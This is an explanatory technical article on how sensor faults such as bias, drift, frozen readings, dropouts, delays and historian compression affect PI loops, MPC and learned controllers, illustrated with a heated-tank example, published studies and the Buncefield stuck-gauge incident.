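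Losing a sensor can leave a controller with variables that are hard to control separately. Qin and Badgwell recount a simulation of this problem in a regenerator, which burns coke off the catalyst in a refinery's cracking unit. The controller regulated the flue gas composition and two temperatures. When the oxygen analyzer failed, only the two temperatures remained, and they responded to the manipulated variables in nearly the same way. A supervisory routine detected this and kept only the temperature with the higher priority. With the routine switched off, the controller made erratic moves after the same failure. Commercial products now screen for such combinations at every step or penalize large moves, because designers cannot test in advance every set of variables that failures might leave.

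The moves of a large controller are harder to anticipate. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015), warn that when a large MPC loses variables, it is relatively likely to make unexpected moves as it optimizes again with the rest. Even if these moves are correct, an operator may question them and switch the controller off. They suggest splitting a large controller into several smaller ones where the interactions are weak. A fault then disturbs fewer valves, and switching one controller off leaves most variables under control. However, splitting loses some of the benefit of optimizing the whole unit at once.

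### What stays in range gets through

All of these responses require the system to detect a failure first. Qin and Badgwell report that most of the MPC products they surveyed counted only complete failures beyond set limits as sensor faults, and that the products generally did not detect significant bias or drift within normal limits. Vendors may have added checks since then. Twelve years later, Forbes and colleagues still listed degrading instruments among the reasons MPC performance declines over time.

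Unlike a PI loop, an MPC program does produce one clue to a bad measurement, the correction to its predictions. On the heated tank, this correction would reach −3 °C when the thermometer reads 3 °C low. In McMillan and Weiner's interview *Model Predictive Control* (2013), the consultant Mark Darby recommends following the correction as a sign of model accuracy, and investigating when the controller starts to run against a new set of limits, since an instrument problem may be the cause. A person has to interpret both signs, because feed water 3 °C colder moves the correction by the same amount.

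The table compares the usual responses of the two conventional controllers with those of a neural policy that receives only measurement values. The comparison assumes no separate fault detector.

| Fault | PI loop | MPC | Neural policy without status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad status | Goes to manual and holds the valve, or moves it to a preset position | Runs on its prediction, then may drop the variable; switches off if the variable is critical | Calculates an action from whatever number arrives |
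| Missing value | Same as bad status, if the system marks the gap | Same as bad status; may skip a few updates for a slow analyzer | Cannot calculate until other software fills the gap, then acts on the filled-in number |
| Stuck value, labeled good | Drives the valve toward a limit, unless the reading stuck at the set point | Also keeps moving toward a limit | Repeats the same action if its other inputs are steady; otherwise depends on training |
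| Slow drift, labeled good | Holds the reading on target while the true value moves away | Same, with a slowly growing correction | Shifts its action by an amount that depends on training |

In the first two rows, only the conventional controllers have a planned response. In the last two, none of the three controllers detects the fault, although the PI loop's behavior is easy to predict. A stuck reading can do more harm in a PI loop than with a policy that reacts only to present readings, because the PI loop's integral term can keep growing.

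### The protections under a learned controller

Reading values without their status is an easy mistake even in conventional software. *DC block feedback status handling*, a post on a forum for Emerson's control systems, describes pumps whose motor drives communicate over a network. When communication fails, the drives stop, and the control system keeps the last value and marks it bad. The software block for the pump apparently ignores the mark, so the screen still shows the pump as running. A policy that takes the pump's state as an input would receive the same false value.

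Data platforms can remove a measurement's status before training begins. Cognite's *Status codes* explains that the company's industrial data service returns only good points by default and treats points without a status as good. A training set drawn this way contains few of the readings taken during instrument failures. If the source never recorded a status, the set may contain all of them, labeled good.

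A learned controller that receives only numbers lacks the status signal that would make a PI loop hold its output or an MPC program drop a variable. It also cannot distinguish a measured value from one that an operator typed in or, without timestamps, a steady reading from an old one. Engineers can partly make up for this by giving the policy each reading's status and age as extra inputs, or by writing external rules that switch the policy off when an essential reading goes bad. The extra inputs help only if they varied during training.

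How much protection remains below a learned controller depends on its position in the control system. If it sends set points to PI loops in an existing DCS, as a supervisory system does, those loops still check the status of their own readings and can go to manual. Protective trips keep working as long as they have their own transmitters. The loops can also limit the set points they accept. With limits of 75 and 85 °C on the heated tank, a policy that asked for 95 °C because of a false reading would have its set point limited to 85 °C. But if the tank's own thermometer read 3 °C low, the true temperature would settle at 88 °C.

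Emerson's blocks also have a timer that detects when the host computer stops writing valid values. If the host was writing set points, the loop returns to automatic control with a local set point when the time runs out. If the host was writing valve positions directly, the loop goes to manual. Similarly, a GE manual describes a loop that continues on a set point the user chose when the incoming set point has bad status.

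The timer would not catch a policy working from a frozen reading, because the policy would keep writing plausible set points on time, and they would be labeled good. The program that runs the policy could instead mark its set points bad whenever an essential input is bad or too old. The loop below would then fall back without new protective logic, if engineers had enabled its fallback option.

Information also has to flow upward, from the lower loops to the supervisor. According to the definitions that Cuadrado Alvarado reproduces, DMCplus reads a code for each manipulated variable at every cycle, which shows whether the loop below it can still move. A learned supervisor without such a code would keep sending set points to a loop that had been switched to manual. If it were still training, it would learn that changing the set point has no effect on the tank.

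## How does a sensor fault change what a learned controller does?

A wrong reading that passes the status and range checks enters a learned policy as an ordinary number. For a small error b in a reading y, the action changes by approximately

Δu ≈ (∂π/∂y) · b

where π is the policy and ∂π/∂y is its slope, the distance that the valve moves for each degree of change in the reading. The simplest policy for the heated tank is a straight line, u = 50 + 2(80 − y), which opens the valve by 2 percentage points for every degree that the reading falls. If the thermometer starts to read 3 °C low, the slope of −2 times the error of −3 gives +6, and the valve opens from 50% to 56%.

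If the valve stayed at 56%, the tank would end up at 87.2 °C. It never gets that far, because the reading rises as the tank warms and the policy closes the valve partway again. Let k be the policy's gain (2% per °C) and K the gain of the process (1.2 °C per percent of valve opening; the PI tuning constant shares the letter but is a different quantity). The tank settles where the policy and the tank formula agree:

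x − 80 = −b · kK/(1 + kK)

Here kK is 2.4, so the tank settles at 82.1 °C with a reading of 79.1 °C and the valve at 51.8%. A PI loop with the same thermometer would settle at 83 °C. The straight-line policy overheats the tank less, but only because it corrects every error less fully, including real ones.

| Controller | True temperature if the thermometer reads 3 °C low | True temperature if the feed water is 3 °C colder |
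|---|---|---|
| Policy with k = 0.5 | 81.1 °C | 78.1 °C |
| Policy with k = 2 | 82.1 °C | 79.1 °C |
| Policy with k = 10 | 82.8 °C | 79.8 °C |
| PI loop | 83.0 °C | 80.0 °C |

In every row the two errors add up to 3 °C, so lowering the gain to reduce the error from a bad thermometer increases the error from cold feed water by the same amount. The policy with k = 2 leaves a visible error of 0.9 °C on the display, but this is not enough to identify the fault either, because colder feed water produces the same reading and valve opening.

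### The slopes of a trained policy

A neural network's slope changes with its inputs, so a 3 °C sensor bias might hardly move the valve at one operating point and move it a long way at another. Engineers can calculate the slope at any point, but a large error may push the input into a region that training never covered, where the slope at the normal operating point says little about the network's output.

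*Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (Turan and Jäschke, 2024) describes one such controller, a neural network trained to turn noisy measurements from a simulated distillation column directly into plant inputs. Engineers can restrict the network to chosen measurements, and the paper also proposes an automatic way to select the important ones. The controller's output has zero slope with respect to any omitted measurement, so a fault in that sensor cannot reach the valves. But the controller also loses any information that sensor could have given about a fault in another.

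A policy may also have to control a quantity that it does not measure, relying on other sensors. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy reads two temperatures in a simulated reactor and outputs a valve opening. Training rewards it for keeping the valve opening small and a concentration near its target, but the policy does not receive the concentration as an input. If one of the thermometers became biased, the concentration would probably shift, and the policy would have no concentration measurement to correct it with. In operation, a PI loop keeps the valve signal equal to the policy's output, so the loop would show zero error even if a biased temperature had made that output wrong.

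With several inputs and outputs, the slopes form a table called the Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of reading and action. Suppose the tank policy also reads the feed water thermometer and opens the valve by 0.83 points for each degree that the feed cools. If the feed thermometer reads 3 °C low, the valve opens by 2.5 points, which by itself would heat the tank by 3 °C. Feedback from the working tank thermometer then reduces the error to 0.9 °C. The same 3 °C error in the tank thermometer would leave the tank 2.1 °C off, because the feedback would rely on the wrong reading.

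A related number, the Lipschitz constant, is an upper limit on the slope over a whole range of inputs. The straight-line policy has a constant of 2% per °C, so an error of 3 °C can move its valve by at most 6 points in one step. The bound on movement doesn't limit the damage, because the same 6 points may be harmless in one state of a plant and dangerous in another. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (Altinses and Schwung, 2026) uses both the slope and the Lipschitz constant to derive criteria for whether part of a network amplifies or dampens a local input fault.

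### Bias, drift, sticking and spikes

The type of fault matters as much as its size. The table below applies the four main faults to the heated tank under four controllers, each acting every ten seconds. The first is the straight-line policy with k = 2, which has no memory. The second has a simple form of memory, applying the same line to the average of its last ten readings. The third is an optimizer with a trained model, which has correctly learned that the tank closes 10% of the gap to its final temperature every six minutes. The optimizer starts from the latest reading, predicts an hour ahead, and picks the valve opening that brings the predicted temperature at the end of that hour to 80 °C. The fourth is the PI loop, included for comparison.

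| Fault | Straight-line policy | Same line, averaged readings | Optimizer with trained model | PI loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias: reads 3 °C low | Tank at 82.1 °C | Tank at 82.1 °C | Tank at 81.0 °C | Tank at 83.0 °C |
| Drift: reads 3 °C high after 60 days | Tank at 77.9 °C | Tank at 77.9 °C | Tank at 79.0 °C | Tank at 77.0 °C |
| Stuck at 79.5 °C | Tank at 81.2 °C | Tank at 81.2 °C | Tank at 80.3 °C | Valve opens fully |
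| Spike: one reading of 140 °C | Valve at 0% for one step | Valve at 38% for ten steps | Valve at 23% for one step | Valve at 0% for one step, then at about 48% |

Averaging does not reduce bias or drift, because every reading in the average has nearly the same error. The optimizer does better because it relies partly on its model. When it predicts an hour ahead, the influence of the starting reading shrinks to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the tank temperature is off by 35% of the bias. If it predicted only six minutes ahead, the tank would be off by 90% of the bias and would settle at 82.7 °C. However, relying on the model also means that 3 °C colder feed water would leave the tank 2 °C too cold. Most MPC programs correct their predictions in a way that avoids this second error, but the correction brings back the full 3 °C error from the bias.

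When the thermometer is stuck, the first three controllers settle at a fixed valve opening, which leaves the tank as uncontrolled as when a failed reading switches a PI loop to manual.

Spikes are the only fault for which memory has an obvious use, and even then it can make things worse. The policy without memory shuts the valve for ten seconds, so the tank loses at most 0.17 °C if it can cool by no more than 1 °C a minute. Averaging limits the valve's movement to 12 points but stretches it over 100 seconds, and the tank loses about 0.4 °C. Averaging does worse because the valve cannot close below 0%. This limit cuts off most of the spike's effect when the policy reacts to it all at once, but none of it when the spike is averaged.

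A trained recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, could use memory better than an average does because it can compare readings with its own earlier actions. It could learn that the tank never cools by 3 °C in ten seconds, or that a reading should not stay still while the valve moves, but it would need examples of such faults in training. It would probably still miss slow drift. A sensor that drifts by 0.05 °C a day changes by only 0.017 °C over an eight-hour memory, which is far less than ordinary measurement noise.

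Results from robots suggest that a learned controller needs training with sensor faults to handle stuck inputs. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), a robot policy completed 2.7% of its tasks when the camera overlooking the scene froze and none when the camera on its wrist froze. After training in which black frames replaced some of the camera images, the rates rose to 53.0% and 30.0%. The improvement is large given that black frames do not look like frozen images. However, a camera image contains far more information than a temperature reading, so the percentages do not carry over to a process plant.

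### When a wrong decision does little harm

When a learned policy chooses from a few fixed actions, a small sensor error has no effect unless it switches the policy to a different action. In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, a learned policy picks one of two airflow levels for each zone every 15 minutes, based on the time, the current temperatures, the sunshine and the weather forecast. The experiment used large errors, replacing a random share of the indoor temperature readings with values drawn from 10 to 40 °C, while the comfort band was only 19 to 24 °C.

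In a simulated building with one zone, the temperature was outside the comfort band 0.08% of the time with healthy sensors, 1.18% with 10% of the readings replaced, and 11.19% with 80% replaced. In a building with four zones, the share of time outside the band rose from at most 1.4% to between 36% and 60%, depending on the zone. The energy cost fell by 11% in the first building and by 27% in the second.

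The researchers also tested faults lasting up to five minutes and concluded that these did more damage than isolated ones. Part of the difference comes from how they counted faults, since five-minute faults with a 10% chance of starting each minute corrupt about 40% of the readings. In the worst-affected zone, these faults led to a violation rate of 43%, compared with 28% when isolated faults corrupted 40% of the readings. In the single-zone building, the rates were nearly equal, at 4.2% and 3.6%.

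Saad Saoud's ventilation simulation gave a much milder result: even at eight times the normal drift, the controllers made wrong decisions at only 7% of steps, and the outcomes hardly changed. Each controller followed a fixed rule, such as boosting ventilation whenever the reading reached 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, rather than a learned policy. Without any drift, measurement noise made the controller disagree with one that had the true values at 1.21% of steps.

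If the stated 6 ppm a day is the standard deviation of one day's random step, the error after 30 days would typically be about 33 ppm at normal drift and about 260 ppm at the highest setting, which was eight times normal. But an on/off rule makes a mistake only when the true value and the reading are on opposite sides of the threshold, and the carbon dioxide level in this simulation was often far from the threshold. Mistakes could also have only a small effect on the main measure in this building, because the level exceeded 1,000 ppm at 41% of steps with perfect readings, compared with 48% with no control.

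Saad Saoud also combined drift with missing readings and checked whether any controller crossed preset limits of a 10% disagreement, a change of two percentage points in the time above 1,000 ppm, or a loss of one point on a 100-point comfort scale. None did. The abstract mentions eight combinations of controller and condition, but the methods section and conclusion give 48, from three controllers and 16 conditions. The eight is probably a mistake, since 48 matches the described experiment. The combined test stopped at four times normal drift, so the 7.00% comes from a separate test of drift alone.

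He found that a controller using the median of its last three readings disagreed with the ideal one at 6.31% of steps under normal drift, more than twice as often as the controller that used raw readings. The median reacted late when the level crossed the threshold. Smoothing would probably do less harm in a plant that changes little between readings.

### Constant errors and noise

A simulated satellite allows a direct comparison of noise and persistent errors. In *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control Under Unknown Perturbations*, Zhang, Peng and Bai (2025) used reinforcement learning to train policies that turn a satellite until its antenna points in a chosen direction. They counted a direction as reached when the antenna was within 10° of it. They trained a separate policy with each type of fault present and tested each policy from six starting positions.

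The policy trained with gyroscope noise, a new random error at every time step with a standard deviation of 0.1° per second, kept the antenna on target. The policy performed badly with a constant bias drawn from a distribution of the same width. Drift consisted of random steps that accumulate over time, and the policy succeeded only when the parameter that sets their size was 0.0001. It failed at 0.001 and 0.01.

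These drift settings are not directly comparable to the tolerable noise, because the drift steps add up. After 2,500 seconds, the typical error is 50 times the drift parameter, or 0.05° per second at the setting of 0.001 and 0.005° per second at 0.0001. The policy therefore failed with an accumulated error about half as large as the noise it could tolerate, although the raw drift settings look about a thousand times smaller than that noise.

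Physics partly explains the difference between random and constant errors. Random errors of opposite sign largely cancel before they can turn a heavy satellite, while a constant error keeps pushing in one direction. A controller that relied only on a gyroscope with a bias of 0.1° per second could hold the reading at zero while the satellite turned at that speed. After 100 seconds, the antenna would have left the 10° window. But the policy also received the satellite's orientation, which it could in principle have used to correct the error.

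Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to training. The simulation drew new noise at every step but a new bias only at the start of each episode, so the policy was trained on far fewer examples of bias. Lack of memory could be another obstacle, since a single set of readings does not show whether the gyroscope is biased. To detect a bias, the policy would have to compare the orientation at two different times.

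Another of their tests supports the idea that training matters. They misaligned the orientation sensor by fixed angles of 15°, 18° and 21° and added random errors to the control torques. The policy kept the antenna on target 98% of the time, about as often as with no faults. The misalignment was much larger than any error in the gyroscope tests, but it was the same in every training episode, so the policy could learn to compensate for it. A policy trained this way would presumably point the antenna in the wrong direction if the sensor were realigned.

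### Where in the past the model looks

Models with memory rely on some parts of it more than others. Gupta (2026) examined this in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, using TokaMark, an open benchmark built on data from MAST, a British fusion experiment. The models predict the electric current in the plasma 100 milliseconds ahead from 150 milliseconds of readings, but they do not control the plasma. A drop in the current is an early sign of a disruption, a sudden loss of control over the hot plasma that can damage the machine's walls.

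Gupta trained four models on complete data and then replaced parts of the readings with zeros. The error of a recurrent network rose by 212% when the last fifth of the window was missing, but did not change measurably when the first 60% was missing. XGBoost, a decision-tree model that uses summary statistics of each signal, degraded by at most 37% when the end of the window was missing. Gupta could only approximate that fault for XGBoost and calls the figure conservative.

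XGBoost was not more robust in every test. When zeros replaced half of all readings at random, its error rose by 145%, compared with 57% for the recurrent network. Repeating the last valid reading in each gap brought the recurrent network's error back to normal in that test. The same fix mostly worked when the last tenth of the window was missing, but not when larger parts were missing. A model that relies on the newest readings can tolerate scattered gaps, because a recent value is always available, but not a long gap right before the prediction.

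Zeros are also an unusual fault. They are often far from the true value and would fail many range checks, so these tests are better evidence about missing data than about silent faults. Gupta trained each model only once, on 200 plasma pulses, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

An alarm based on the recurrent network's predictions gave advance warning of 52% of the disruptions with healthy sensors and of none when the last quarter of the window was missing. After Gupta filled the gap with each sensor's average from the training data, the alarm gave warning of all 50. That result looks too good, because a model is unlikely to predict better with a quarter of its data missing. All 50 test pulses ended in a disruption, so a system that always raised the alarm would also have scored 100%, and the false alarm rate is unknown.

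### From worse forecasts to worse actions

When a trained model is part of an optimizer, a sensor fault first changes the model's forecast. The most systematic evidence on this step comes from *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), which describes a benchmark called SensorFault-Bench. The benchmark uses records of air quality, a wind turbine, an electrical transformer and freeway traffic. It adds one of eight faults to the past readings and leaves the future values that the model must predict unchanged. The faults include drift, noise, spikes, stuck sensors, missing data and timing errors.

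Each fault has a severity between 0 and 1. Drift, for example, ranges from no offset to 0.75 standard deviations of the signal, and the largest spike is 7.5 standard deviations. For every fault, the benchmark divides the mean squared error with the fault by the error without it, averaged over all severities, so a ratio of 2 means the fault doubled the error. A model's score is its highest ratio across the eight faults.

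The ratio has to be read together with the error itself, because a poor model can have a low ratio too. On the turbine data, repeating the last measured power had a worst ratio of 1.32, so even the worst fault raised its error by only 32%. But that forecast is the same whatever the controller does, so it is of little use to an optimizer, which has to know what each possible action would do.

Accuracy on clean data was a poor guide to accuracy under faults. On the turbine data, two other models were slightly more accurate than a recurrent network when the sensors were healthy, but the recurrent network had both the lowest ratio and the lowest error at its worst fault. On the traffic data, the most accurate model with healthy sensors had the second-highest ratio. An engineer who chose a plant model by its error on clean historical data could easily pick one that handles faults poorly.

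The most damaging fault also depended on the task. For air quality and turbine power, where the models predicted a single quantity, errors in the values, especially noise, did the most damage. For the transformer and traffic data, where the models predicted every channel, missing and stuck readings did more damage. In a follow-up test on the transformer data, Windmann and colleagues found that reducing the target to a single temperature usually changed the worst fault from missing or stuck readings to errors in the values.

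The benchmark excludes closed-loop effects, so a doubled forecast error does not mean that a controller's actions are twice as bad. Suppose a fault makes the heated tank's model predict 3 °C too low at every valve opening. The optimizer would open the valve an unnecessary 2.5 points. Suppose instead that the fault halves the predicted effect of the valve, from 1.2 to 0.6 °C per percent, but leaves the forecast for the current opening correct. The optimizer would then move the valve twice as far as necessary at its next correction, even though the forecast error was zero. A plant test would have to measure both the forecast error and the error in the valve's predicted effect.

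In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) tested a learned model inside a control loop by replacing a physical sensor with the model's estimate on a self-driving race car, a modified Lexus. A version trained without sensor faults could cause the car to leave the track. The car raced reliably despite sensor failures when it used a version that had first learned to reconstruct signals the team had deliberately corrupted with offsets, noise and constant values. The controller used the estimate in the same way in both cases, so the difference came from the model that produced it.

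To document a similar event, a process plant would have to record the true value, the sensor reading and the controller's moves. Yokogawa's published results from Fadhili cover savings and manual interventions, which would not reveal a faulty thermometer.

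## What happens when readings freeze or arrive late?

A flat trend line can mean that the process is steady or that the reading has stopped following it. If the heated tank's thermometer has shown 80 °C for an hour while the tank's temperature was changing, there are four likely causes.

| Cause | What produces the flat line | What a live controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck instrument | A mechanism jams while the electronics keep transmitting | The same value, however the tank changes |
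| Lost connection | A link fails and the receiving program keeps the last value | The last value before the failure, until the link returns |
| Deadband | A server withholds updates until the value has changed by a set amount | A working reading that moves in coarse steps |
| Historian compression | The archive discards most readings and draws straight lines between the rest | The normal reading, since compression alters only the record |

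A deadband can disturb a loop even when no instrument is faulty. If a server with a deadband of 1.6 °C last sent 79.5 °C, a PI controller keeps opening the valve until the tank passes 81.1 °C. The reading then jumps, the controller closes the valve, and the tank cools until the reading jumps again. The loop can keep cycling this way.

### A loop with a frozen input

If a thermometer sticks at 79.5 °C, the PI loop slowly opens its valve all the way. With the same tuning constants as before, the valve opens by 0.1 percentage points a minute, so it takes about eight hours to open fully from 51%. The water would start to boil after about three and a half hours. If the thermometer stuck at 75 °C, the valve would be fully open in 40 minutes.

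If the thermometer sticks at 80 °C, the error stays at zero and the valve stays at 50%. The loop appears to work, but it no longer responds to disturbances such as colder feed water.

When one reading freezes, a policy without memory keeps responding to its other inputs as if the frozen value were current. With the tank thermometer stuck at 80 °C, a policy that also reads the feed water thermometer could still correct for colder feed water, but it would do nothing about scale on the heating coil, because only the tank thermometer could reveal it. A frozen reading can also contradict the working ones. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) simulates this with a robot arm whose shoulder sensor always reports −1.5 radians, wherever the joint is.

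When a sensor freezes, a policy with memory receives a sequence of identical readings. If engineers trained it in a simulator that adds random noise to every reading, it has probably never seen ten identical readings in a row, so its response is largely a matter of chance.

### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

A stuck gauge contributed to one of Britain's worst industrial fires, at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. According to *Buncefield*, a report by the regulators who investigated, the COMAH Competent Authority, Tank 912 was filling with petrol from a pipeline on December 11, 2005. At 3:05 a.m. the level on the control room screen stopped rising, but the tank kept filling. The supervisors relied on alarms to control filling, and the gauge's three high-level alarms all used the same stuck reading, so none could sound.

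An independent switch should have closed the pipeline valves when the petrol reached a higher level. It didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that holds its test lever in the working position. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. The vapor exploded just after 6:01, when more than 250,000 liters had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

The reading was wrong for about two and a half hours before the tank overflowed. The pipeline's flow was 550 cubic meters an hour until it rose to 900 shortly before the explosion. At the lower rate, the tank would have taken in nearly 1,400 cubic meters in that time, almost a quarter of its capacity. An automatic controller, conventional or learned, that relied on this reading to stop the flow at a chosen level would have failed in the same way.

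The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on August 31. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor. Howard (2013) notes in *The Buncefield Incident* that the gauge was working when the engineer left, so he appeared to have fixed it, but it kept sticking after each visit. The site's defect log did not record the 14 failures. Engineers who trained a model on that autumn's level data would have had no reliable way to find and remove the stretches of false readings.

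### Blank readings and old ones

When no new reading arrives, the software must still pass a value to the controller, and whether it passes a zero or repeats the last reading can greatly affect the process. Suppose the heated tank's thermometer drops out for two of every seven readings. If the software passes zeros, the straight-line policy with a gain of 2% per °C opens the valve fully each time it receives one, and the tank settles at about 86.3 °C. If the software repeats the last reading, the tank stays at 80 °C. A range check would not reject the zeros, because 0 °C is within the transmitter's range, but a rate-of-change check would.

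*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, September 2026) tested the same pattern of dropouts with camera images, using a simulated robot arm that moves a can into a bin. The arm's controller predicts a short sequence of movements from each image, carries out the first two steps and then takes a new image. Seven or eight predictions therefore cover each moment, and the controller averages them. When Jiang replaced two consecutive images out of every seven with zeros, as a camera driver might do after a timeout, the success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.510. A single stale image, or a camera that froze for as long as the dropout, lowered the success rate by at most 0.08.

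Taking the median of the predictions instead of the average raised the success rate with blank images to 0.690. The median stays within the range of the good predictions as long as fewer than half are bad. However, a policy that receives a blank image often outputs a wrong movement within this range, which the median cannot filter out. With three blank queries out of seven, the success rate was 0.120 with the average and 0.185 with the median. With four, it was zero for both. Jiang tested blank images on only one task, in simulation.

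Stale images did little harm in Jiang's tests because the freezes lasted only about four steps, so the images were only slightly out of date. Other robot studies, in which the faults lasted longer, found the opposite order. *Blackout vs. Freeze* compared the robot's movements when its wrist camera was frozen with those when the camera was working. For the first 20 steps their directions were almost identical, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00. Between steps 50 and 79 they were essentially unrelated, with a similarity between −0.10 and 0.07.

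Freezing the wrist camera from the start made one of the models more dangerous than blacking it out. Sustained forces above 100 newtons occurred in 36% of episodes with a frozen image and in none with a black one. In ten trials per condition on a real robot, the model succeeded nine times with the scene camera black and five times with it frozen. It failed every time the wrist camera was black or frozen.

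*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six robot models on delayed, frozen and replayed images, and their average success rates fell from 92.5–98.8% to 16.6–34.5%. The models still succeeded 68–86% of the time with brief blackouts or noise, but only 10–29% of the time when they lost one camera view entirely, which is about as bad as with stale images. The duration of a fault therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the image is old or missing.

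Late readings are old readings that keep arriving. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) writes a constant delay τ as

o(t) = s(t − τ)

where s is the true state and o is what the policy receives. In a steady tank the delay makes no difference, because the old temperature equals the present one. After a disturbance, the policy keeps correcting an error that its earlier moves have already reduced. Because the heated tank responds slowly, the same straight-line policy can tolerate a delay of about 52 minutes before the temperature swings start to grow. With a gain of 10% per °C, the limit is about 8 minutes. The higher gain gives better protection against cold feed water, but it makes the loop much more sensitive to delay.

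The delay can also vary over time or differ between sensors. A policy might then combine a current temperature with a steam flow from a minute ago and act on a state that the plant was never in.

### Ten readings through a swinging door

Historian compression changes the record engineers use to build learned controllers, though it does not delay or freeze the live signal. Many historians use swinging-door compression, which stores a reading only when a straight line can no longer approximate the readings since the last stored one.

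AVEVA's *Compression testing* describes how the company's PI historian selects readings to archive. The program stores the last archived value and the latest reading, called the snapshot. It draws two lines from the archived value, one to a point slightly above the snapshot and one to a point the same distance below it. This distance is the compression deviation, and the slopes of the two lines set the allowed range. When a new reading arrives, the program calculates the slope from the archived value to that reading. If the slope is within the range, the program discards the snapshot and makes the new reading the snapshot. The lines to the new snapshot can narrow the range but never widen it. If the slope is outside the range, the program archives the snapshot and starts again from there.

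The table applies this to the heated tank, with a reading every six minutes and a compression deviation of 1.6 °C, or 1% of the transmitter's range. According to a column in Control Global, plants keep the 1% setting largely out of habit from when storage was expensive. An operator opens the valve from 50% to 60% just after the reading at minute 30. Slopes are in °C per six minutes.

| Minute | Reading | Slope from last archived value | Allowed range | Archived? | Value in the reconstructed record |
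|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 °C | – | – | Yes | 80.0 °C |
| 6 | 80.2 °C | First snapshot | – | No | 80.2 °C |
| 12 | 79.8 °C | −0.10 | −1.40 to 1.80 | No | 80.4 °C |
| 18 | 80.1 °C | 0.03 | −0.90 to 0.70 | No | 80.6 °C |
| 24 | 80.3 °C | 0.08 | −0.50 to 0.57 | No | 80.7 °C |
| 30 | 79.9 °C | −0.02 | −0.33 to 0.48 | No | 80.9 °C |
| 36 | 81.1 °C | 0.18 | −0.33 to 0.30 | Yes | 81.1 °C |
| 42 | 82.4 °C | 0.34 | −0.08 to 0.30 | No | 82.1 °C |
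| 48 | 83.2 °C | 1.05 | −0.30 to 2.90 | No | 83.2 °C |
| 54 | 84.2 °C | 1.03 | 0.25 to 1.85 | When the slope next changes | 84.2 °C |

The reading at minute 42 falls outside the range, so the program archives the previous one, from minute 36. It keeps three of the ten readings. The largest error is 1.0 °C, at minute 30. This is consistent with the guarantee in AVEVA's *swinging door compression* that the error never exceeds the compression deviation.

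### Training on the straight lines

The guarantee limits the size of the error but not its effect on a model. In the reconstructed record, the tank starts to warm at minute 0, half an hour before the operator opens the valve. In the first six minutes after the valve moves, the real readings rise by 1.2 °C and the reconstructed ones by only 0.18 °C. A model fitted to that interval would underestimate the valve's immediate effect by a factor of more than six, and an optimizer that planned only one interval ahead would move the valve too far by the same factor.

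Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, compressed and then reconstructed three flow records from BP plants, each with a reading every ten seconds for nearly three hours. The reconstructed records had less variance than the originals, and their averages had shifted by a few percent of a standard deviation. Two of the signals were linear before compression, but a standard test classed them as nonlinear once the compression factor, the ratio of original to stored data, exceeded 3. All three became more predictable, which would lead an engineer to overrate a forecasting model.

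Thornhill and colleagues recommend caution in using compressed data for such analyses up to a compression factor of 3, and advise against it above that. In an archive from another company, only 5 of 21 tags met the limit, and one had a factor of about 94. Thornhill and colleagues also describe how to detect compression afterwards. On a straight line, each value is the average of its two neighbors, so the second difference is zero. The example above has ten reconstructed values and seven zero second differences, which leaves three archived points and a factor of 3.3. Rounding errors complicate the count, and reconstructing the data at a longer interval than the original underestimates the factor.

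A later test on synthetic signals gave less clear results for learned models. *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, 2025) found that compression lowered the standard deviation by 8% and that aggressive settings hid 35% of brief anomalies. On a temperature signal, compression reduced the average error of linear regression from 0.20 to 0.04 but raised that of a classical time-series model from 0.23 to 0.70. The improvement is probably not good evidence about the models, since the straight lines in compressed data are easy to predict. The paper's text reports that the regression's squared error rose, but its tables show that it fell.

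A live controller receives the uncompressed signal. In the example, the raw readings before the valve opened changed by between −0.4 and +0.3 °C from one step to the next, while the compressed record rises by a steady 0.18 °C per step. A policy that uses the change since the last reading would encounter noise in operation that was absent from its training data. A stuck thermometer sends a perfectly smooth signal, which could look more like the training data than a healthy thermometer's signal does. Compression also makes old faults hard to remove from the data, because a stuck thermometer and a healthy one in a steady tank may both leave just two archived points.

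### Telling a stale reading from a quiet one

Time stamps are the easiest way to test for stale readings, but a program has to read the right one. Under the OPC Foundation's *7.11.3 SourceTimestamp*, the source time should show when the value or its status last changed, so a working thermometer in a tank at a steady temperature can have an old source time. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.11.4 ServerTimestamp*, the server time shows when the server received the value or knew it to be accurate, so it is the better sign that the connection works. Neither time stamp reveals a jammed gauge that keeps transmitting.

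A heartbeat is a counter that a device increases at a fixed interval. If the counter stops, the receiving program can detect that the device or the link has failed, and a quiet signal does not cause a false alarm. A heartbeat has a similar limit, though. The Buncefield gauge would probably have passed this check, since the system that displayed its level was still running. Some compression software can also store a value periodically, even when the signal is quiet. gfoidl's *Swinging Door*, the documentation of a software library, describes a maximum interval after which the program always stores a value, so a longer gap in the archive means that data stopped arriving.

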